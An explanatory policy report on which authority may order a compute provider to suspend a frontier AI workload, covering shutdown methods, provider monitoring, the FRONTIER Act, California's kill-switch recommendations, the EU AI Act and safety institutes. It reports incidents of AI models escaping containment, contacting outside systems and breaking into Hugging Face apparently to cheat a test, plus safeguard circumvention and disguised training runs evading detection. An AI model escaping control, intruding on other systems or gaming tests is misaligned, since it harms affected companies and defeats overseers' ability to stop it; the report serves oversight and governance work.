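# Who may order a compute provider to suspend a frontier AI workload

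## Compute providers, AI workloads and what a suspension order does

A compute provider is a company that runs the data centers and chips behind AI systems, for paying customers or for itself. Frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, need so many chips that few companies can host one. If such a system appears to be causing grave harm or about to cause it, the company hosting it may be able to stop the system. A suspension order is a legally binding instruction to temporarily halt or restrict a particular computing job.

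Who should be able to give that order is an open question. The candidates are a regulator, a government AI safety institute, a court, national-security officials, and the provider acting on its own judgment. The triggering authority is whichever of them initiates a suspension. The addressee is the party the order legally binds, which can be the compute provider or the developer, the company that built the model. Most current bills bind the developer.

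### How a frontier model runs on a provider's machines

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) defines a workload as a computational task, meaning particular software running on a particular set of machines. One computer, or node, may hold several AI chips. Linked nodes form a cluster, and a data center houses the clusters and supplies their power and cooling. A frontier workload can occupy tens of thousands of chips at once.

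Training produces the model's weights, which are a file of numbers. The chips calculate, exchange results and then start the next step, and every step waits for the slowest chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) puts this cycle at about a second. To serve the model to users, which is called inference, the developer loads a copy of the weights onto a much smaller group of machines and adds copies on other groups as demand grows. A training run is therefore usually at one site, while a popular model runs at many. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) rates training as very hard to relocate, because the chips must stay in step, and inference as moderately portable.

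Training and use are no longer clearly separate, though. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, often with software tools, and its weights are adjusted based on how each attempt scores. The model is therefore already acting during training, and it can do damage before it is released. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on September 20, 2026, an internal OpenAI research model got out of a restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot.

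### Ways to stop a workload

There are five main methods, and each leaves something running.

| Method | What stops | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Halting a training job | Further learning, and anything the model was doing inside the run | Copies already in service; saved weights remain on disk |
| Ending model serving | Answers and actions from the machines concerned | Copies with other providers; any training run in progress |
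| Revoking an account | Everything the customer runs with that provider, harmless work included | The customer's work elsewhere; other customers' copies of the same model |
| Cutting network access | Traffic into and out of the cluster | Computation inside it, and whatever the model has already set going outside |
| Cutting power | All computation in the building, other customers' included | Every other site; saved weights remain on disk |

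Providers are most familiar with revoking accounts. Heim and colleagues call this "highly feasible" because providers already routinely control their hardware, both physically and through management software. They also list less severe measures, such as turning off one workload or reducing the customer's share of chips. Cutting the network connection is effective against only some dangers. It would immediately stop an agent from sending commands to outside machines, but a large conventional training run would continue because it exchanges little data with the Internet.

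Cutting power is the least selective way to stop a workload. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sorts responses to loss of control (an AI system acting outside its operator's ability to direct or stop it) into three classes of severity. It puts denying compute and splitting up networks in the middle class, and shutting down power infrastructure in the highest, where governments would accept catastrophic collateral damage to avoid something worse. That highest class concerns whole grids. Switching off one data center does far less harm, but it still stops every tenant's workloads.

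None of the five can stop a copy that nobody has found. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) write in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that shutting down an AI system is technically fairly straightforward if it remains inside data centers. Once it has spread widely across personal computers, they doubt that a shutdown is feasible at all, and someone would first have to locate the hardware. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that other people and systems may already have acted on the model's output, which a shutdown would not reverse. A suspension order is therefore most useful in the early hours of an incident, which is much of the reason the decider's speed matters.

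### Securer, record keeper, verifier, enforcer

The case for involving compute providers draws heavily on Heim and colleagues, who compare these companies to banks and airlines. Governments already require banks to check customers' identities and report suspicious payments, and require airlines to refuse boarding in specified cases. Heim and colleagues propose four comparable roles for compute providers.

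As a securer, the provider protects the model's weights and other secrets against theft. This matters for suspension because a stolen copy can run on machines that no order reaches. As a record keeper, it keeps information on who used which machines and for how long, which investigators can consult after an incident. As a verifier, it checks who the customer is and whether the workload matches what they declared. As an enforcer, it restricts or withdraws access to compute.

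Heim and colleagues insist on keeping verification and enforcement separate. A provider might act on intelligence from a law enforcement agency without having noticed anything itself. A suspension order depends on this separation, which lets the provider carry out a decision it could not have reached from its own data.

### What a provider can learn without reading customer data

Providers generally design their services so that they cannot inspect a customer's code or data. According to Heim and colleagues, who drew partly on interviews with six commercial providers, they still have information on the customer's identity and payment details, the hardware rented and hours used, power consumption, traffic between nodes and, at some companies, how busy each chip is. From this, a provider can probably work out the type of workload and how much compute it has used.

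Tens of thousands of chips under a fairly constant load, exchanging data in regular ways and communicating little with the outside, suggest large-scale training. A provider can also calculate the most computation a customer could have used by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the rental time. A customer that rents 20,000 chips for 90 days, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, cannot have used more than about 1.6 × 10^26 operations. That ceiling is above the 10^26 operations at which a US executive order, rescinded in January 2025, required developers to report a training run. It would justify a question to the customer but would not prove a violation, since the same amount of computation could have gone into several smaller models.

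A provider cannot tell from outside which model is running, what data went into it, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues conclude that stopping a specific model, as opposed to a customer, is "currently not possible" without directly observing customer code or data. Yet their own examples of enforcement include disabling an AI system that behaves like a computer worm. A provider could do this, but only by shutting down a workload or account that someone else had identified. The limit presumably matters less where the provider offers the model as a ready-made service, an arrangement that Heim and colleagues exclude from their definition.

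In 2024 the best-known classifiers told AI workloads apart with about 95% accuracy on laboratory data, and Heim and colleagues thought that even a 5% error rate might be too high for reports to a regulator. A later classifier, described in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026), separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. It used nine readings that Nvidia chips already supply, such as temperature and power draw, sampled once a second over 1,404 runs. Five seconds of readings were nearly as good as thirty. The classifier mistook about 3% of other workloads for training, and its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised workloads. The largest machines in the experiment had eight chips, far fewer than a frontier cluster has.

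Kimpson and colleagues put the measurement entirely outside the operator's control, using a power meter on the facility's supply. In simulations, the method caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Over a day, it still caught at least 87% of runs that used the best disguise they tried. In small-scale training, that disguise required 93% to 267% more compute for the same result. But they had no measurements from a real facility, and other machinery whose power use has a similar rhythm would trigger the same alarm.

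Two older difficulties remain. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that a cloud provider's apparently separate customers might be one actor who has split up a job. Providers also still cannot see some details of a workload, so they depend on customers agreeing to prove them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how "confidential computing", which runs code in a sealed part of the hardware, could let a customer prove specific facts about a workload without exposing the code or data. Heim and colleagues had hoped for this in 2024.

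A provider can now tell whether a workload is training rather better than it could two years ago, but its ability to tell what a model is doing has hardly improved. For a suspension, what the model is doing usually matters more. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, says that its monitoring software watches chips, network and nodes and automatically takes faulty nodes out of rotation. The warning signs it describes are memory errors and slowing jobs, which a cluster running a dangerous agent might not show.

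This affects how an authority should word an order. A provider may need the developer's help to obey "suspend this model". It can obey "suspend everything this customer runs on these machines" without that help, but doing so would stop much more than the model.

### Developer and provider as addressees

How much is gained by binding the provider depends on who owns the machines.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, mainly rents its computing capacity. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* lists agreements with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, a $50 billion investment in infrastructure with the data center company Fluidstack, and the whole capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1, which has over 220,000 Nvidia chips. The headline of an article in The Information, *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*, gives a total for such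 deals. Each provider has its own staff and can shut down its own machines, so an order to one of them does not depend on Anthropic's cooperation, but it leaves the others running. To withdraw Claude everywhere, an authority would have to bind either Anthropic or every provider that hosts Claude.

Other developers own their data centers. Meta, for example, uses its computing power mainly for its own purposes. Heim and colleagues argue that such a company should not escape a provider's duties by describing its use as internal. An order to the provider then goes to the same company as an order to the developer. It may still help if it goes to the people who run the data center rather than the research team, but no separate company would carry it out. Outside checks are also harder, because the owner controls all the software that would produce the monitoring data. Rahman and Tajdari conclude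 that a regulator could rely on chip readings from an owner only if the hardware prevented tampering.

Some providers compete with their tenants. Google develops the Gemini models and supplies computing power to Anthropic. SpaceX leased out Colossus 1 after its own AI business had moved training to a second site, according to Elon Musk's remarks in Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. An order to such a provider works the same way technically as an order to any other. The provider's stake in a rival's downtime becomes a serious problem mainly when the provider itself decides whether to suspend the workload, under whatever rights its contract gives it.

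Ordering the developer, rather than the compute provider, to stop a workload would often be best, since the developer knows which jobs run which model. But the developer's own shutdown can fail. TechSpot reports that in the September incident at OpenAI, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a human acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then did not work, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. Stopping a run could take longer if the developer disputed the danger or the model had tampered with the developer's systems. The developer also has no control over a thief running stolen weights on rented machines.

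A tenant controls its own programs, but not the host's operating system, the software that divides machines among customers, or the hardware. The provider controls those lower layers, so it can take away the machine a workload runs on whether or not the tenant's own controls are working.

OpenAI has since strengthened its own shutdown controls. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, a job needs authorization each time it requests model output, and the system refuses the next request from any job on the stop list. The delay occurs because stored authorizations take time to expire. If the system breaks down or someone tampers with it, it refuses all requests. The system covers research workloads, while the models that OpenAI serves to the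 public have separate means of shutdown.

With tools like these, an order to the developer can be quick and precise if the developer obeys and the tools work. An order to the provider is cruder, but it does not depend on the developer's obedience or its tools, at least where the provider is a separate company. An authority could also issue orders to both, requiring the developer to stop a named model within a set number of minutes and the provider to cut off the developer's account if the developer fails to do so.

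### Where the decision falls

An emergency stop has four steps: detecting a possible danger, deciding whether to act, executing the decision and reviewing it afterwards. In OpenAI's incident, detection took minutes and execution took hours. Gruetzemacher uses a similar sequence of detection, verification, response and recovery, and matches it to the cycle that the US standards agency NIST recommends for computer security incidents. The question of who may order a suspension concerns the second step, and the party best placed to decide is not necessarily the one best able to detect the danger or the one that can carry out the suspension.

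People can also decide in advance when to suspend a workload by writing a rule, which may be the only option if an incident moves too fast for them to respond. In August 2026 OpenAI described a rule for its own staff under which a team is expected to pause an activity if it cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. For accidents, Gruetzemacher favors automatic circuit breakers of this general sort, similar to the halts that stop trading when a stock market falls, but favors deliberate, authorized escalation against a system that actively resists control.

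Review includes deciding when to lift the order. Gruetzemacher warns that the incident can start again if a provider restores service before anyone has removed the cause.

Four tests apply to any body that might order a suspension: legal power, knowledge, speed and answerability. A body has legal power if the law lets it issue a binding order to this recipient to stop this kind of workload, and the order would survive a challenge. Power over developers does not automatically extend to the companies that rent them chips. The body has enough knowledge if it can tell a real danger from a false alarm and identify the workload precisely enough for the recipient to act. Speed is the time from a credible alert to a binding order, including at night and on holidays, compared with how fast the harm could spread. Answerability is about who can make the decider give reasons, overturn the order and compensate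 those it wrongly harmed, and who can hold the decider to account for ignoring a warning.

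## A regulator that issues the order itself

An administrative order is a command that a government agency issues on its own authority. It binds the recipient without a judge's prior approval, and courts review it afterwards, if at all. In March 2019, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX with such an order after two crashes abroad. The order bound the airlines that flew the aircraft, although Boeing had designed it.

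Most proposals for suspending frontier AI bind the company that built the model, and cover the company whose machines run it only indirectly or not at all. The most detailed is section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives that would let the Secretary of Commerce act before a court reviews the decision. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers would instead require the government to petition a court. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls this draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

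### The emergency procedure in the FRONTIER Act

*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the July text of the bill published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's work on a frontier model at any stage, from training to public release. The Secretary could also stop the company from using the model internally. Section 8 would be the federal government's only way to stop a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, and it went to two House committees that day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

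The bill defines that ground fairly narrowly. A catastrophic risk is a risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also arise in one of a few listed ways, such as help with building a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or the model evading its developer's or user's control. "Imminent" covers a danger that is present or impending, so the Secretary can act before the harm happens.

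The Secretary first makes a preliminary determination that such a risk exists. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official, but does not need that official's agreement or a technical assessment. The developer then gets notice, a chance to be heard and a chance to fix the problem before the Secretary issues an order. If the danger is too imminent for these steps, the Secretary can issue the order without them but must serve written reasons for doing so with the order.

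The provisional order takes effect as soon as the Secretary serves it on the developer. It must name the developer and the model, describe the dangerous activity, give the preliminary basis and a timeline for compliance, and set out the conditions for lifting the order. It can be narrower than a full suspension. For example, the Secretary might block only certain users or channels of access, or allow the model to run as long as a particular safeguard is in place. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days, and the Secretary cannot issue a second one against the same activity unless the facts are materially different.

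A developer that objects has ten days to apply for an expedited hearing inside the Commerce Department. The Secretary must hold the hearing and decide within 30 days, and may appoint the hearing officer. At the hearing, the Secretary has to hand over all the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it.

To continue the suspension, the Secretary must issue a final order, which requires a full written finding. That finding must include a technical assessment if the Secretary has published methods for making one. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding for each renewal. The developer may ask the Secretary to lift an order, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days.

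Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on June 1 and the developer applies for a hearing on June 11. The decision could come as late as July 11. The Secretary would then have five days to issue a final order before the provisional order lapses on July 16. The final order could run until mid-October without renewal.

No court may review or pause the provisional order until the final order is issued, except on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. The developer in this example could therefore spend more than six weeks under suspension before a judge considered the evidence. It could then sue, but only in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which would have to set a schedule within ten days. The suspension would stay in force unless the judge ordered otherwise, and the judge could set it aside only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.

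The July text also seems to leave a gap in judicial review, because it allows courts to examine a provisional order only after a final order has followed it. If the Secretary let a provisional order lapse, the developer could apparently go to court only with a constitutional claim. A baseless six-week suspension might then escape ordinary judicial review because the Secretary never tried to extend it. Committees of Congress would receive a copy of the provisional order within three days, which is some check, but the Secretary would not have to publish it.

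The Commerce Department could issue a binding order without a judge. Anyone who violates an order faces civil penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, and willful violators face up to ten years in prison. If a company still refuses, the Attorney General has to go to court, where the judge must order compliance once the government has shown a violation.

### What changed after July

Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who led the bill with the California Republican Jay Obernolte, has since revised it. She announced the revision on November 19, 2026, with a section-by-section summary, and promised the full text later (Targeted News Service, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), which compared the revision with two rival bills on December 4, reports that it leaves stronger state laws in place, whereas the July text barred states from putting new transparency,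 outside audit and incident reporting duties on developers. It also reports that Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, although Trahan has said that the two are still talking.

On suspension, Hashim and colleagues report only that the government would have the power to block dangerous models. Their comparison does not cover the emergency procedure, and the July text is still the detailed source for it. At least one sponsor, Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, wanted the bill to go further. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that he was asking for new wording on containment, meaning measures that keep a model inside its test environment, after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

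### Whether the order reaches a compute provider

Section 8 does not mention compute providers, but it binds the developer, its affiliates and their successors, so it would clearly cover a data center company in the same corporate group. It also binds any other person who knows of the order and "acts in concert or participation with" the developer in the suspended activity. Whether that includes an independent company renting out the chips is open to interpretation.

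The phrase closely follows Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which sets out who must obey a federal court's injunction. Courts have applied that rule to internet companies with mixed results. In *Blockowicz v. Williams* (2010), a federal appeals court held that a website operator was not in active concert with people who had posted defamatory statements, because it had merely left the posts online. In *Arista Records v. Tkach* (2015), a federal court in New York held that an order against a pirate music site also bound Cloudflare, which routes and protects web traffic, because Cloudflare knowingly kept serving the site.

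A compute provider that keeps a suspended training run going looks more like Cloudflare, because the provider continuously supplies chips and power and the run would end without them. A provider that continued after receiving the order would probably be violating it, and the daily fines apply to everyone the order binds. But the two cases concerned court injunctions, and a judge might read an agency's order more cautiously.

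Even on the favorable reading, the provider's duty depends on its link to the developer. If a thief runs stolen weights on rented machines, the host is not acting together with the developer, who wants the copy gone, so an order against the developer would not bind the host. The same probably holds for a company that hosts an openly published model it downloaded itself. The July text extends an order to modified versions of the named model, but it does not add to the people who must obey. Section 8 is therefore strongest against a developer who refuses to stop, and much weaker where the developer has already lost control of the model.

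The order binds an outside company, such as the compute provider, only once that company knows of it, and nothing requires the Secretary to tell the provider. The order must identify the developer and the model but need not identify the cluster or the customer account. Heim and colleagues found that a provider generally cannot tell from outside which model a customer is running. Facing fines of up to $10 million a day, a provider would therefore have good reason to cut off the whole account, including harmless work.

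Section 8 also gives only the developer a chance to cure, a hearing and a way to ask the Secretary to lift the order. If a provider switches off its largest customer and the customer sues for breach of contract, section 8 gives the provider no protection. The bill does grant broad immunity to the independent organizations that assess the largest developers. A short amendment could let the Secretary serve a compute provider directly, require the order to identify accounts or machines where possible, and protect a provider that complies in good faith.

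### California's recommendations

California is considering a similar power at state level. Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on September 18, giving the state's Government Operations Agency until November 16 to recommend changes to AI safety law. One change to be considered was a "kill switch" for frontier models. An independent verification organization, a body with the expertise to examine AI models for safety risks, would have to keep checking that the switch worked. The order gave nobody the power to use such a switch and only directed the agency to assess whether the idea was feasible and likely to be effective.

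On November 18, Newsom released the agency's answer, a report called *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends that companies prepare verified protocols for shutting down their own models and that the state have authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. As in the FRONTIER Act, courts would review the order after it was issued.

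The report does not name the official who would decide. That is a serious omission in an emergency power, because a developer or provider needs to know, at any hour, whose instruction to obey. One candidate is the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which the agency consulted. It runs a warning center around the clock, and developers already report critical safety incidents to it under a state law passed in 2025. But its staff are emergency managers who would need outside technical advice.

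The recommendations are aimed mainly at developers, and LAist's headline, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026), presents them that way. The report also mentions power and internet companies, which suggests that some thought was given to acting on a data center from outside.

Cutting the electricity is a poor way to suspend a workload. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials could currently cut an AI system's power both lawfully and quickly. On-site backup power is another obstacle. It kept data centers running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. A compute provider controls the machines that the backup supply powers, so an order to the provider would be more useful than one to the utility.

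None of this is law. The legislature would have to pass a bill, and Newsom's successor would probably sign it, since his term ends in January 2027. Checking kill switches also depends on verification organizations that the state has not yet certified. The executive order gives the agency until May 2027 just to publish the application requirements.

### The SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the European Commission

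Two other federal proposals appeared around the start of December. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from House Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and House Republican Celeste Maloy. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release. The Secretary of Commerce could block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous and could issue emergency halting orders.

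Those emergency orders would be available almost immediately after enactment, while most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. For more than a year, the Secretary might hold the power to halt a model without much of the testing that should inform that decision. The sequence is still defensible, because a government that waited for the full testing system would have no way to respond to an emergency before then.

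Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get a license before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organizations would assess the model. The developer would have to show that the model is safe before the public has access, so the regulator would not have to prove danger in a hurry. Licensing offers less protection against dangers that arise before release, such as the escape of the OpenAI model during training in September.

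All three federal bills would place a new regulator in the Commerce Department. For the SAFE and MONITOR bills, the comparison by Hashim and colleagues lists duties for AI developers and none for compute providers.

Under the EU AI Act of 2024, the European Commission, the executive of the European Union, supervises general-purpose AI models through its AI Office. It has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, and ask the company responsible to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls these measures requests, but the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for failing to carry them out.

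Under the Act, the order goes to the "provider", meaning the company that develops a general-purpose model and places it on the European market. Despite the name, a cloud company that only rents out chips is not a provider in this sense.

The Commission also has more power over the EU market than over the computers that run a model. Withdrawing a model from sale in the EU would not stop a data center in Texas from running it for American users. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market, so a dangerous training run may fall outside the Commission's power. The Commission works mainly through correspondence, evaluation and dialogue with companies, which usually takes weeks or months, so its powers suit a model with a persistent defect better than one that is currently attacking other systems.

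| Proposal or law | Decider | Addressee | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, section 8 (July text) | US Secretary of Commerce | Developer and affiliates; others who knowingly take part | House bill, under revision |
| California's recommendations | The state, official not named | Mainly the developer | Report to the governor; needs legislation |
| SAFE AI Act | US Secretary of Commerce | Developer | House discussion draft |
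| MONITOR Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Developer | Senate bill |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Developer, which the Act calls "provider" | In force |

### The case for a regulator, and its weak points

A regulator's main advantage is that it can learn from more than one company. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the new Under Secretary would write the rules, receive incident reports and registrations, and license and oversee the independent verifiers. An office that had read reports from every frontier developer might recognize a failure or false alarm it had seen before at another company. A judge who gets one emergency application lacks that background, and a compute provider knows only its own customers.

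Section 8 would also create a record of the government's reasons. The Secretary would have to give a preliminary basis at the start, explain in writing any decision to skip notice, and disclose the supporting information at the hearing. Even if a court saw none of this for six weeks, the record would limit how far the government could change its justification afterwards. Section 8 would also make one official responsible for the decision, so Congress would know whom to question if the department received a warning and did not act. However, that official is a member of the president's cabinet and so is exposed to political pressure.

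Supporters have praised this part of the bill in statements collected by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan in *What They're Saying*. The Alliance for a Better Future welcomed its "meaningful emergency response authority". Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, called the whole bill by far the best on AI safety in any jurisdiction, but said it had flaws he wanted fixed. A sponsor's office naturally picks favorable comments, so these show little more than that the bill has informed backers.

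The most immediate doubt is that the regulator would have formal responsibility without the expert staff to carry it out. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* raises this problem. The Act's July text establishes an Under Secretary appointed by the Secretary, but it appropriates no money for the office and gives it no power to subpoena documents after an incident. The Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold that defines a frontier model, currently 10^26 operations, but could not lower it if smaller models became dangerous.

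The bill relies on independent verifiers for expertise. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk at one of the largest developers would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. In the same collection of statements, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment expects outside evaluation to build capacity quickly. That is plausible over a few years, but the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, so there might be no licensed verifier to make a referral in the first months. The referral duty would also cover only developers large enough to need a permanent verifier, probably about five companies. For other developers, the office would depend mostly on what they chose to put in their own reports.

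These deadlines also limit how fast the system can react. Once the Secretary is convinced, a provisional order could go out within hours. But developers would have up to 72 hours to report an ordinary critical safety incident, and verifiers would have the same time to make a referral. The sponsors included a faster notice for imminent threats, but it helps only if the developer recognizes the threat as imminent. The runaway training run at OpenAI in September lasted only hours, so a similar one could end days before the Commerce Department heard of it.

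The bill's other weak point is its trigger for suspension. A company has to report a loss of control even if it has harmed nobody, but the Secretary can suspend a model only for an imminent catastrophic risk. The escaped OpenAI model contacted an outside chatbot, which is a loss of control by most definitions, but the Secretary would have struggled to argue from those facts that 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage was imminent. The bill sets no figure for how probable the catastrophe must be. Its definition of catastrophic risk comes almost word for word from state laws about what developers must disclose, and a threshold that works for disclosure may be too high or too vague for deciding whether to take a model offline.

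One can defend a vague trigger on the grounds that a precise one would miss unforeseen dangers and that vagueness is tolerable if the order is short, but this defense would be more convincing if courts could review the order sooner. The Secretary could reduce the uncertainty by publishing in advance the methods for judging these risks, which section 8 of the bill allows but does not require. Congress could also set a lower bar for a shorter stop, so that a confirmed loss of control was enough for a pause of two or three days. As drafted, the bill requires the same level of danger for provisional and final orders, and the only difference is how firmly the Secretary must have established that danger.

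Colgan and colleagues argue that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would do it. The criticism applies to section 8, because the July text places no explicit duty on developers to maintain a tested means of shutdown, and no duty at all on compute providers before an emergency. California's report is better because it proposes that companies prepare shutdown protocols in advance and that a third party verify them. A regulator could extend this preparation to compute providers by keeping a list of night-time contacts, agreeing on how an order should identify an account, and running drills. A court could not make these preparations, because it acts only when someone brings it a case.

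## An AI safety institute as adviser or as decider

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities but usually cannot compel anyone to act on its findings. Britain set up the first in November 2023, and the United States soon followed. Their staff already do the kind of technical work that a new regulator in the Commerce Department would have to learn. A government could therefore let its institute order a suspension itself, instead of advising a regulator or minister who gives the order.

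### What the institutes can do today

The UK AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, is part of the government's science and technology department. It has no statutory power to examine a model or stop one, and it tests models by agreement with their developers. It had more than 100 technical staff in 2025.

The American institute began under the Biden administration as the AI Safety Institute, and the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). It recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but most writing about it still uses the name CAISI.

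Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let CAISI test models before release, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports. Google and Microsoft also run data centers, but the agreements cover models, not the workloads in those data centers. Neither CAISI nor its British counterpart can give a binding order to a developer or a compute provider.

An executive order President Trump signed in June 2026 did little to change this. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* explains that the order's testing framework is voluntary for developers. The order also directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA, rather than CAISI, to design the classified tests that determine which models the framework covers.

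CAISI also has a small budget and unstable leadership. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. A new director lost the job within days in April, the next one resigned after a few months, and the center has had only an acting director since. It has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said CAISI was recently asked to report informally to a White House office, and critics fear its findings could be altered or muted as a result.

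CAISI's advice has still helped, at least once, to end a restriction that other officials had imposed. In June 2026, after researchers at Amazon got around the safeguards on one of Anthropic's models, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, which then withdrew two models. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026) recounts that Anthropic built a new safeguard that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. CAISI checked it and called it "extraordinarily strong", and the Secretary of Commerce withdrew the controls.

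The EU's AI Office both advises and decides, because it is part of the European Commission, which can fine developers. The Commission can demand access to a model, including its source code, without the developer's consent, and can appoint independent experts to evaluate the model. These powers, too, apply to the developer rather than the compute provider.

### Whether the tester should decide

The argument for letting an institute decide is that it knows the models better than any other public body, and that harm could spread while it passes its findings to a separate decider.

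An institute that has spent weeks testing a model knows more about it than a judge or minister does, but it may know little about an incident. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to cheat on a cybersecurity test. One of them was an unreleased research prototype. According to Spencer Fane, Hugging Face detected the intrusion and began containing it before learning that OpenAI was responsible. CAISI might never have seen the prototype under an agreement to test models before public release.

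An institute's tests also do not show where a model is running, which the institute would need to know before ordering a compute provider to act. A law could require developers to keep the institute informed of where they run each model it has tested.

Gaps in the science also limit what an institute can learn from testing. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's proposals for a federal AI law, Khan (2026) points out that there is no accepted method for measuring loss of control. Evaluators do not agree on methods even for cyberattacks and biological weapons. The advantage an institute gains from testing may therefore be smallest for loss of control, the danger that most needs an emergency stop.

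Sending a finding from one office to another takes minutes, but persuading an official who did not run the tests can take much longer, particularly if the evidence is ambiguous and the official fears shutting down a product that millions of people use. Once convinced, a separate decider can still act quickly. In June the Commerce Department gave Anthropic about 90 minutes to comply. An institute and a regulator could avoid most of the delay by agreeing in advance on what evidence would justify a provisional order and by sharing an on-call roster.

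### Access, candor and second opinions

Developers give the institutes access to their models partly because the institutes cannot punish them. If an institute could order a product offline the same day as a bad test result, developers would have reason to share less, share it later and send everything through lawyers. This objection to letting institutes order suspensions is strongest in Britain, because most leading developers are American and the UK institute has little leverage over them.

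In the United States, access is already less voluntary than it looks. Anthropic promised the government pre-release access to its frontier models as part of the settlement that ended the June controls, and the Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose those controls. OpenAI has proposed that Congress make CAISI's evaluations mandatory once CAISI has enough capacity. A statute could therefore secure access to the model, but it would be less able to secure candor, such as an engineer's unprompted remark that one of the company's own tests looked odd.

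The other objection is that an institute with the power to suspend would be judging its own alarms. Its staff would have a stake in being right, both about the alarms they had raised and about their earlier reassurances. If the safeguard that CAISI praised in June failed, CAISI would have to decide whether to suspend a model on grounds that showed its own assessment was wrong. A separate decider would find that decision easier. Courts could correct a mistaken suspension afterwards, but they would rarely learn of an alarm that the institute's staff had persuaded themselves to dismiss.

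### Investigators and regulators in aviation

American aviation has kept the adviser and the decider separate for half a century. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and makes recommendations, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues orders. Congress made the Board fully independent in 1975 because investigators may need to criticize the regulator. The law also generally keeps the Board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, so companies have less to fear from an honest investigation.

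The Board cannot ground an aircraft, but it can subpoena documents and witnesses. This suggests that an AI safety institute need not rely on voluntary cooperation, even if another body issues the orders. Congress could give CAISI a legal right to examine models and logs and question staff after an incident, while leaving the power to order a suspension with the Secretary of Commerce.

Action can be very slow when one body advises and another decides. A fuel tank explosion destroyed TWA Flight 800 in 1996. That year, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended that the FAA require measures to keep explosive vapor out of airliners' fuel tanks, but the FAA did not issue a final rule until 2008.

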